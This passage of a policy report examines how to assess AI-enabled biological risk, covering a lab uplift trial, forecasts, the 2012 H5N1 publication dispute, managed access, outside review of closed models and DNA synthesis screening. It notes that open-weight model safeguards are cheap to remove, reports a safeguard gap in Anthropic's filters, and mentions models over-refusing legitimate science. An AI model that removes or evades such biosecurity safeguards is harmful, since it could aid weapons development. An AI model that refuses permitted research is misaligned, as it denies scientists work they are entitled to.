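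The second reading gained support in November 2026, when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked closely at the DNA task, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to use, a step people can do entirely at a computer. Sixty of the 77 people in the language-model group requested materials, and Hong's team had recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as if most had failed at the lab work.

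But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Their notebooks recorded which pieces they used in their last attempt. Only 33 people used the right ones, and four of these used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate at the bench from 21 per cent (12 out of 56) to 41 per cent (12 out of 29).

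The higher figure is probably a slight overestimate. People who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether the others would have failed there anyway. These counts also cover only the group with language models, so they don't give a new estimate of uplift. They do show that wrong advice caused some of the failures that had looked like a lack of skill.

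Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, and they suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published one, and the only large laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old.

### Multiplying the estimate

Risk assessors care about whole chains of stages, but multiplying a one-stage estimate to cover a chain assumes that it applies independently at each stage. If the estimate of 1.4 times per task held independently at three stages, the combined effect would be 1.4³, or about 2.7 times (2.9 with the less rounded figure of 1.42). Cubing the ends of the interval gives 0.74³, or about 0.4, and 2.62³, or about 18. So the same evidence seems consistent with AI more than halving an attacker's chances and with AI multiplying them by 18.

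Both ends of this range are extreme. The true effect would have to be at the very top of its range at all three stages to reach 18. If the errors at the three stages were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and the range would shrink to roughly 0.9 to 8. (This assumes the interval is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, which it roughly is.) The right range is probably between these two, because part of the uncertainty is about the models' average usefulness, which affects every stage.

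The top figure is also impossible for the people in the trial, because 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the sequence, and 18 times that is about 119 per cent.

The stages were not independent, either. Someone who is careful with cells is likely to be careful with DNA, and participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Hong and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences in skill between people, gives an effect of 1.32 times for the actual three-task sequence, about half of what multiplication suggests.

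| Estimate of the effect on the three-task sequence | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Completions that Hong and colleagues observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Their statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Per-task estimate multiplied, with unrelated errors | 2.7 | 0.9 to 8 |
| Per-task estimate multiplied, with the same error at every stage | 2.7 | 0.4 to 18 |

To get a firmer answer, a body would have to follow a much larger group of people, and the same people through every stage. By a standard approximation, a trial needs about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. The body would also need to know the starting rate, since a doubling from one in a million matters much less than one from one in ten.

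### Cost and timing

The main obstacle to running such a study is a shortage of people who can do it, not money. This trial took four of them more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, according to METR, whose account comes from one of the people who ran it. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions unrelated to Gamow's test, cost $2.9 million.

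The trial was also slow compared with the industry. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, and two of them, from OpenAI and Anthropic, became available to participants partway through. METR proposes continuing to use benchmarks for each new model and running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are still informative. An international body could usefully organise this work, because several governments and companies could then share one trained team.

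The proposal depends on developers being able to undo a release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, it's too late to do this after release. RAND tested several such models and found that their capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. The trial of an open-weight model would therefore have to come before its release, and few developers will want to wait six months.

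A trial of novices also covers only one kind of attacker. Experts need less help and could plausibly do far more with it, so a model could appear low-risk in a trial of novices and still help experts cause serious harm. METR thinks trials with expert teams are feasible but much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success on a new problem is difficult to define.

### Expert forecasts

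Assessors cannot run an experiment to find out whether an epidemic becomes more likely, so they ask people to estimate it.

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, what the trial would find. They overestimated how many novices would complete the core sequence, especially in the language-model group. They expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the language-model group to complete it, but the actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

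This is a fairly bad miss, and it should lower confidence in expert opinion about AI and biology generally. But it was also useful, because several people revised their estimates of current risk downwards as a result, according to METR. They could do this only because they had written down a prediction.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also estimated how uplift would affect risk. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If they are right, risk rises much less than uplift, presumably because attackers face other obstacles. This forecast is the hardest to check, because human-caused outbreaks are so rare that it could take decades to find out whether the risk had doubled or risen tenfold.

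The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. This was surely partly because they had learned something, but they may also have been conforming to the group. A body that reported only the narrowed range would hide the earlier disagreement, so it would be better to publish the forecasts from before and after the discussion.

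### The sceptical review of 2024

A literature review is the cheapest method and the one that international panels use most. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is the best-known sceptical example. It examines whether a specific AI model or system could increase biological risk, covering both the theories of how that might happen and the tests of those theories. It concludes that popular concerns about AI and biological risk "are not supported by the available scientific evidence" and calls for more rigorous studies.

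That was a fair description of the evidence in December 2024, but there was very little evidence to describe. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer, according to Hong and colleagues, and most human studies had tested planning and information-gathering on paper. With so little research, the lack of support for an effect was only a weak reason to think there was none.

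Parts of the review are now out of date. Models have since outperformed experts on several of the tests it could have considered, and Zhang and colleagues have found large uplift on computer-based tasks. Its complaint about rigour has held up much better, since the first large laboratory trial found far less uplift than benchmark results or forecasters had suggested.

A body relying on reviews would have the same problem on a larger scale, because it can summarise only the studies that people have chosen to do and publish. Reviews are good for finding gaps, so a sensible body would use them to decide which trials to fund.

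### Reviews of biological design tools

Assessing a biological design tool is harder than testing a chatbot. Reviewers can record what the tool predicts or designs, how well it does so on known examples, what data its developers used and whether the public can download it. Such a review, like RAND's grading of tools by risk, shows where to look more closely but not whether a design would work outside the computer.

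Reviewers often can't safely test whether a model can design a dangerous pathogen. Scientists can build and test AI-designed viruses that infect only bacteria, but making a dangerous human pathogen to check a model's design would create the hazard the test was meant to assess. Reviewers therefore have to test harmless substitutes and argue that the results carry over to dangerous pathogens. An expert body would need to say openly how much its conclusion depends on that argument.

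Reviews of tools also tend to assume a skilled user. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents based on language models can carry out the first interactions with such tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. These interactions fall far short of producing a working design, and Lee, Worland and colleagues recommend testing the agents' design abilities directly. Until someone does, a grade based on the assumption that only specialists can use a tool may be too low.

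Researchers warn in a *Science* paper, covered in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), that developers sometimes release new biological AI models "without conducting basic safety assessments" of a kind that would be standard in other high-risk sciences.

### What the developers concluded

AI companies have to decide whether to release each model, and with what safeguards, before better evidence is available. Most large developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger protection for models that reach them. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The virology scores and similar results have influenced their more recent decisions.

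When companies say they can't rule out that their models provide dangerous help, they mean they lack the evidence to exclude it. That is consistent with the Hong trial, which didn't rule out a doubling of success either. This uncertainty is a sensible reason for precaution, but some readers take the statement as a finding that the models do provide dangerous help, which the companies have not shown.

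In Anthropic's 2026 tests, biologists with doctoral-level training who used Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on exercises involving virology and the planning of a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plan was not fully viable. The model substantially helped experts in a written exercise, but its effect on what anyone could do in a laboratory is unknown.

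Companies set their own thresholds and grade their own tests, which makes it hard to compare one company's judgement with another's. Much of the detail is unpublished, and getting access to it would be one of a new body's main problems. Even with only public information, though, a body could usefully ask every company the same three questions: what the model can do, whom it helps and by how much, and what the company infers about risk. At present, companies often treat their answers to the first two as an answer to the third.

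### Benefits and defences

The Hong trial tested ordinary laboratory skills. Learning to grow cells six days sooner would help a student, a small company or a hospital laboratory in a poor country, and honest users far outnumber attackers. An uplift trial therefore measures both a benefit and a hazard, and its organisers should report the result as both.

Defensive gains belong in the last term of the formula at the start of this section. If AI speeds up vaccine development or helps a health agency notice an outbreak earlier, a successful attack does less harm. The assessor should count such a gain from the day somebody can use it. A vaccine design protects nobody until a manufacturer has tested and produced the vaccine, which usually takes much longer than downloading a model.

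An assessment should weigh a safeguard against the benefits that safeguard would remove, because governments usually decide on one safeguard at a time. No government has to choose between a world with AI-enabled biology and a world without it. For example, more than 100 researchers support the *Science* paper's proposal that governments limit public access to a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data and leave most biological data open. The loss to count is the research that this data would have made possible for people who could not get approval, not every benefit of AI in medicine.

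Safeguards on chatbots also have drawbacks. METR mentions models that refuse to answer legitimate scientific questions, a problem that will grow as the models become more useful to scientists. An evaluator can directly measure how much these refusals hinder research by giving working biologists the same model with and without its safeguards.

According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and also to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Staff who work on both goals should find it easier to see how a restriction would hinder useful research, but because so much of the money comes from AI companies, they will have to work hard to convince outsiders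 that they are impartial.

An assessment should probably report benefits and harms separately, with the uncertain figures marked, rather than combine them into one net figure. The benefits are frequent, mostly moderate and fairly easy to estimate, while the worst harms are very unlikely and enormous. A net figure would therefore depend almost entirely on someone's guess about the probability of a pandemic, and governments would learn less from it than from two separate accounts.

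### Testing for pandemics first

No expert body could test every model for every possible harm. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and her colleagues proposed in 2025 that evaluators prioritize capabilities that could lead to harm on the largest scale, above all outbreaks that could become pandemics.

Contagious agents should take priority because they can go on causing harm long after an attack. The last term in the formula, the amount of harm, therefore has almost no natural limit, and even a small rise in the chance of a successful attack with such an agent can outweigh a large rise in the chance of a local poisoning. Setting this priority would also help with the shortage of trained staff, since a body that ran only two good trials a year would need to reserve them for major threats.

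Pannu gives another reason in comments reported by Newsmax. She says people have repeatedly failed to predict how AI capabilities would develop, so it is better to prepare for the worst cases when the consequences are this large. The forecasters' errors support her first point, although they overestimated how much the models would help. Poor forecasting is a reason to test, but it doesn't show whether models will turn out to help more or less than expected.

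The proposal needs a companion list of smaller harms to test later. A ranking by scale would put an attack like the salad-bar poisonings in Oregon near the bottom, but small attacks with familiar agents are the kind people have carried out.

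## Seeing evidence that cannot be published

AI companies hold much of the evidence about what their models can do in biology, and they publish only part of it. Governments and scientists also withhold some evidence. An expert body that refuses to look at unpublished evidence may miss the most important facts. But people mostly trust an assessment when others can look for mistakes in it, and outsiders would have to take conclusions based on unpublished evidence partly on faith.

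A body's options for seeing secret evidence depend on why the evidence is secret. A contract can protect a company's trade secret, which loses most of its value once the company's model is obsolete. Only the government that classified a document can decide to release it, and it will rarely show the document to citizens of a rival state. An information hazard stays dangerous for as long as someone could use it to cause harm, whoever owns it.

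### The arguments for openness and for restriction

Publishing lets other people find errors, which matters most when the people who made the errors would also decide what stays secret. It also gets information to defenders, such as vaccine makers and the laboratories that watch for outbreaks. These defenders work in nearly every country, and nobody could list them all in advance.

Supporters of restriction reply that a few qualified reviewers can check the findings and that defenders can receive the details privately. The first point is fairly strong, because few readers of scientific papers try to repeat the work. The second holds only if someone has built a way to get the details to the right people and no one else.

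The best argument for restriction is that publication can't be undone, whereas a journal that holds back a method can still print it later. When the possible harm is a pandemic, even a small chance of misuse may outweigh a real scientific benefit.

Keeping a result secret can be useful even if, as the usual objection goes, other scientists will eventually find it. The delay helps when someone can use the time, for example to fix a piece of software, but much less when the defenders need the secret details to prepare.

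### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60 per cent of those with known infections had died by early 2012. In 2011 two research teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work.

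The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises federal departments, whether the journals should publish. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced that the board had advised publishing the general conclusions but leaving out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

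Twenty-two members of the board explained their reasons in an article on 31 January 2012. All held posts at US institutions, mostly universities. They had assessed both unpublished papers and found the risk of public harm "of unusually high magnitude". They agreed unanimously that full publication would do more harm than good, and called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

The advice was not binding, but the US health department agreed with it and the journals held the papers back. The government also said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people who needed them for public health. The board's compromise depended on that system, which did not yet exist.

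### The WHO consultation

Meanwhile, the two teams and other influenza researchers had announced a 60-day pause in some of their experiments. WHO used the pause to hold a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. It invited 22 people, including some who had taken part in the research, its oversight or its possible publication. Representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating also attended. Under strict security, the participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers and heard from the researchers. They also discussed further unpublished data.

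The group concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Nobody had a practical system for sending the missing details to laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential, and creating one would raise legal problems in many countries. The participants noted that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what the journals had removed. Health agencies, however, could use the findings to watch for dangerous changes in the virus.

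Simple arithmetic shows why confidentiality worried them. Suppose that each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the details, a figure invented for illustration. With 22 readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 20 per cent. With 100 readers it is about 63 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent. A secret that hundreds of laboratories need is therefore much harder to keep than one that only a committee needs.

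From a public-health point of view, the group preferred full publication, once the research had been explained to the public and its safety reviewed. It also wanted the pause on the riskiest experiments to continue until the authorities had set conditions for them. But CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, notes that two participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the US board, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute for infectious diseases.

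The two groups reached different conclusions partly because they were answering different questions. The US board weighed the benefits of publication against the harm. WHO had asked its participants for practical solutions and told them the meeting was not the place to debate the wider concerns. A group that has to find a workable option will give more weight to the fact that redaction doesn't work.

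Who attended probably also mattered. Some participants had a direct stake in publication, and WHO had its own interests. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, its member states had adopted a framework for sharing influenza viruses and the benefits of research on them. WHO warned in December that the H5N1 research must not undermine this framework. A country that supplied virus samples and then couldn't read the results would have had a good reason to stop supplying them. The US board had no foreign members, so it was less likely to feel that pressure.

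### The US board changes its advice

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers after the Geneva meeting, and the US board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. This time the members talked to both authors and to journal editors, security experts and health officials from several countries. They also had unpublished information about how the disease was spreading, and their instructions included a classified briefing.

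The NSABB unanimously advised publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections (*Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The board's standard was to support unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm in the near term, or unless the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought the revised papers met neither condition. These members also thought the data could help health agencies monitor the virus, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to withhold useful information.

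The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted its benefits, since the virus might evolve differently in nature and the monitoring systems of the time were badly equipped to use the findings. Both sides saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive research with people who had a legitimate use for it.

It is hard to know what changed the board's mind. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that Kawaoka credited a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* mentions a clarification in Fouchier's paper that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. The Geneva meeting had also shown that selective sharing was not an option. All of this happened within about six weeks, so nobody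 can separate the effects, and outsiders can't tell whether the classified briefing changed any votes.

The US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The March vote shows that seeing secret evidence may not settle a dispute about it. Eighteen people had the same papers and could question the same authors, but they still disagreed about the fairly basic question of how dangerous the altered viruses were. The board handled this disagreement well by publishing the vote and both sets of reasons, so outsiders could understand the dispute without learning the sensitive details.

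The board acknowledged that it saw the papers too late. Reviewers ought to identify dual-use problems early in a project, but the board received these papers when the experiments were over and the authors were ready to publish. A body that first sees an AI model in the week before its release would be in much the same position.

### A working managed-access scheme

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Wittmann and colleagues, who had built the sort of system that both groups had wanted in 2012, though for far fewer users. They studied whether DNA suppliers' screening software could recognise proteins redesigned with AI. *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's web page, gives the general result that existing software could miss altered versions of proteins of concern, but updated software was much better at flagging them.

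Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, by the company's chief scientific officer, describes how the team handled the secret parts of its work by borrowing a practice from computer security, where researchers keep a newly discovered flaw confidential until someone has fixed it. The team worked privately with DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations for ten months, and delayed publication until the suppliers had widely adopted the fixes.

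The team then had to decide how much to publish. Government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave them conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others wanted more restraint. As a compromise, they published the paper and put the sensitive data and software under managed access at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the non-profit behind the Common Mechanism.

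IBBIS holds the material in several tiers by hazard. The lowest contains summaries that pose little risk, and the higher ones contain sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Researchers requesting access must give their identity, employer and the purpose of the work. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement written for their case that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

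The researchers also gave IBBIS an endowment, whose returns are meant to fund the programme indefinitely. This is a good choice because a donor who has already paid has less influence than one who decides each year whether to renew funding. IBBIS can release material once the risk has subsided, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS has to close.

The IBBIS scheme answers most of the practical questions that the WHO group had raised, including who sets the criteria and who controls access. But it doesn't show that managed access would have worked for the H5N1 influenza papers. DNA suppliers could install a software update without knowing everything about the flaw, so very few people needed the sensitive files, whereas the laboratories monitoring H5N1 needed the details themselves, and quickly.

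It has weaknesses even for its own purpose. A scientist who finds a serious error in the restricted data may be unable to publish the evidence, having promised not to disclose it. A committee will also more readily approve someone from a famous university than an equally honest researcher from an unfamiliar institution. Microsoft's account includes no way to appeal a refusal and no date by which someone must reconsider the restrictions. Without such a date, material can easily stay restricted because nobody has got round to releasing it.

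*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for NTI, proposes managed access for AI tools themselves, with stricter conditions for riskier tools. Managed access could work better for tools than for data if the developer keeps the tool on its own computers and can cut off a user who breaks the rules.

### What outsiders can see of a closed AI model

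A closed model is one that people can use but can't download. Its developer holds nearly all the evidence about it and usually decides who else may see that evidence. Anthropic says it redacted the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) because the full version had more detail on proprietary information, matters that could help someone cause harm, and preliminary analyses.

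These reasons are all understandable, but a redaction may protect the public from dangerous details or protect the company's proprietary information. A reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph can't tell why the text was hidden. Someone has to read the full version to judge whether the redactions are fair.

Companies also see how people use their models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use. The company wrote that AI providers would continue to have a view of threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic withheld the scientists' names to avoid damaging legitimate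 research. Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities, AI safety organisations and industry partners. An international body would have had to rely on Anthropic to share the findings with it too.

Outsiders can still do useful work with public documents. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined Anthropic's judgement that one of its 2026 models could not replace the specialists needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed this was probably right, but criticised the tests and thought Anthropic might have given the model too little computing time on one of them.

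But Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten in all and only three on one part of the chemical assessment. The reviewers couldn't question those experts or read their full comments. They also worried that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside organisations access to assess some other risks.

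### Reviewers with private access

The same review points to a better arrangement, citing SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report. According to SecureBio's report, an outside assessor needs all the non-public data behind the company's conclusion and answers to follow-up questions. The assessor could then publish its own view of the risk without publishing the data. Follow-up questions are important because a written report contains only what its writers thought to include.

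METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is good evidence that a reviewer can see private material and still disagree in public, although it dealt with a different danger, the use of AI to automate research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR also used private information from an earlier review. METR then stated publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. However, METR and SecureBio are both specialist organisations with which Anthropic had reason to stay on good terms.

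Neither organisation could force Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on redactions and on how outside reviewers are selected and what they can access. A summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes reviewers with relevant expertise and no major conflicts of interest who see an unredacted or lightly redacted report and comment on it publicly. The policy requires such a review only in certain circumstances. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help govern the company, request a review and approve the reviewers.

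These constraints are real, but the company wrote them and can change them. The policy went from version 3.2 in late April to version 3.4 in early July. Only a law could give a reviewer a firm right to see the evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework of obligations for developers that gives priority to biological weapons and a few other catastrophic risks. A government agency would review at least once a year which developers the framework covers. A national agency could enforce such a law, but an international panel would still have to ask the agency for the results.

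Finding an independent reviewer is also difficult, because few organisations have the expertise. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the three most common public benchmarks in the biological evaluations of leading AI companies. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe building evaluation tools as a central part of SecureBio's work. When SecureBio reviews a company's risk report, it may therefore be judging conclusions that rest partly on its own test. A second reviewer with different methods would be valuable, although this overlap doesn't make SecureBio's judgement wrong.

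Even an unredacted report can't reveal faults that its writers don't know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the company's safeguards that became public in August 2026. Anthropic searched the chats and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its earlier risk report could not have alerted a reviewer to the gap, because the company had not yet noticed it. To catch such faults, reviewers would have to inspect the systems themselves, which is much more intrusive than reading a document.

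### Government AI institutes

Governments' AI safety institutes have also tested closed models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

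The network's first three joint testing exercises, in 2024 and 2025, covered subjects such as how well models work in different languages and how AI agents handle fraud and cybersecurity. None focused on biology. They were useful mainly for finding out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get comparable results, and biological testing will also require this.

A smaller joint effort did cover biology. The US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including its biological capabilities, before its release in October 2024, and published a report the following month. They had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and they could not have demanded the same from an unwilling company. The two governments are also close allies that have long shared secrets, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether China and the United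 States could do the same.

### Three arrangements for a new body

A new international body could use only public evidence, let a few members see restricted evidence, or leave the restricted evidence to national institutes.

| Arrangement | What the body would see | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only | Scientific papers and whatever companies and governments publish | Everything the body used | Owners can withhold the most important facts |
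| A cleared subgroup with a restricted annex | Secret material that its owners agree to show to a few members | The public report, but not the annex | The other members have to trust the subgroup |
| Reliance on national institutes | The findings that each institute passes on | Whatever each institute publishes | Countries without an institute depend on those that have one |

A body that used only public evidence would still be useful. In January 2012 it could not have judged how dangerous the altered viruses were, but it could have asked how anyone would deliver the redacted details to the right laboratories. This problem turned out to be the main practical objection to redaction. Such a body could also notice when a company has published too little evidence to support its claims, as the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 did. It would be cheap and quick to set up.

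Relying on national institutes makes most sense for classified evidence, because no realistic international body will get much of it. The WHO group read sensitive scientific papers with participants from several countries, but the classified briefing was arranged only for the US board. But a government can pass on only the findings that suit it, and other countries could reasonably doubt a reassuring result from an institute whose government collects taxes from the AI company. Common test methods would help, since outsiders could at least check that the institute had used a sensible test.

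Of the three options, only a cleared subgroup would let the body itself examine a company's private evidence. But the full membership would have to approve conclusions that most members couldn't check, and governments would argue about who got into the subgroup. The H5N1 experience suggests that these groups should be small and disband after reviewing the documents for one case. A permanent subgroup would build up a large store of dangerous information that attackers would have good reason to target.

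A new body should probably work from public evidence as a rule and form a subgroup when a question can't be answered without private material. It should settle the terms before anyone reads the material. The material's owner could ask the subgroup to remove a dangerous detail or a genuine trade secret from its report, but could not veto its conclusions. The subgroup would publish its vote and the reasons on each side, as the US board did in 2012, and set a date for reviewing whether the annex needs to stay secret.

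The body should also publish a list of the evidence it asked for and what the owner refused to show. It would have no power to compel a company or a government to share evidence, so publishing this list may be the only pressure it could apply. Some refusals will be justified, so the owner should be able to add its reasons to the list.

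## Security solutions: who writes safeguards and gets them adopted

An expert body that finds a serious risk will soon have to say what would reduce it. The safeguards proposed for AI-enabled biology apply at four points: a model's training data, its behaviour, access to it, and customers' orders for DNA.

| Where the safeguard acts | What it should stop | How to test it | What an international body could add |
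|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model learning from sensitive data on dangerous pathogens | Train two versions of a model, with and without the data, and compare them on harmless tasks | A common definition of the data that need protection |
| The model's behaviour | A user getting dangerous help | Have independent testers try to get it, and count refusals of honest requests as well | Shared tests, so that results from different countries are comparable |
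| Who may use the model | Unsuitable people using a sensitive tool | Submit invented applications and count the wrong approvals and wrong refusals | A vetting standard that several countries accept |
| Synthesis screening | Someone turning a dangerous design into physical DNA | Run known sequences through the software, and place test orders with suppliers | A count of the suppliers that really screen |

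Restricting data is the earliest safeguard because it applies before a model is trained. The *Science* proposal would limit access to a narrow band of new pathogen data. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), a product of its three-sided dialogue with CNAS, also asks governments to consider limits on releasing models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Properly testing a data restriction requires training a second model for comparison. A university group could afford that for a small design tool, but few companies will do it for a large one. The definition of restricted data also has to be international, or people will get the same data elsewhere.

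Safeguards on a model's behaviour include refusals, and filters on what users type and what the model produces. A tester has to count both the dangerous help that gets through and the honest requests that the model refuses. Any developer can reduce either number to zero by letting the other grow, so a government learns very little from a score for only one of them.

Filters are harder to build for biological design tools because a newly designed protein could be harmful without resembling any known sequence. Teran, a consultant writing for NTI, reports that specialists convened by NTI said in autumn 2024 that researchers still needed to work out how to judge harm from a protein's structure or predicted function. Testers of an open-weight model should also try to remove its safeguard, since RAND found this cheap and easy.

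Testing a vetting committee with invented applications would show how often it approves someone it shouldn't and whether it favours famous universities. If several countries accepted one standard, an honest researcher would need to go through the checks only once.

NTI's specialists also discussed linking two of these safeguards. Design tools could record metadata about how someone used them, and a DNA supplier could check it when judging a customer's intentions. Teran reported that a project to set standards for such metadata was under way. The project will help only if developers and suppliers use the same format.

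Synthesis screening is the easiest of the four to test with numbers. An evaluator runs the software on sequences that specialists have already sorted into harmless ones and "sequences of concern", then counts the mistakes. Judging by its title, Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* makes this kind of comparison, using several screening tools and one dataset from NIST, the US standards agency.

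Even good screening software leaves a lot of work for staff. Suppose, using invented figures, that one order in 100,000 is dangerous, and that the software catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Every 100,000 orders would then produce about 1,000 false alarms and, usually, one real one, and the supplier's staff would have to investigate the customer behind each alarm to find the dangerous order. A test of the software alone would miss the stage at which a tired employee might approve that order.

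### The companies' own protocol

Synthesis screening also has the longest record of the four. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and private organisations then took the first steps against misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactions by companies and government. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, a US consortium of engineering biologists, describes how a *Guardian* reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London flat.

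Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. They agreed on a common protocol for checking orders and customers. Under its first component, each member compares the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with public sequence databases, according to ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*.

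The companies' method was in one respect stricter than the guidance the US government issued in 2010. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* explains that the federal method judged a sequence by its single closest match in a database, whereas IGSC members had a person look through the full list of matches. However, the federal method examined sequences at a finer resolution.

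In 2015 the IGSC became a non-profit corporation in California, according to BioSpace's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*. Gene synthesis companies can be voting members, and smaller companies, non-profits and universities can be associates. It had 23 members by 2022. A supplier must show that it can screen before it joins, but EBRC notes that it need not pass another test afterwards. Membership therefore does not show how well a supplier screens now.

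The IGSC is usually said to cover 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, an estimate that comes from its own member companies and reflects well on them. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) attributes that share to the five founding companies. A later consortium statement, carried by SynBioBeta, says that the IGSC had "grown" to reach about 80 per cent. The industry may have expanded at just the rate needed to keep the share constant while membership more than quadrupled, or nobody may have measured the share again.

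A supplier can screen without joining, so the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* is not justified in inferring that the remaining fifth of production goes unscreened. The more serious problem is that buyers choose their suppliers. Even if careful companies held four-fifths of capacity, they would not stop four-fifths of attempts by people willing to look elsewhere.

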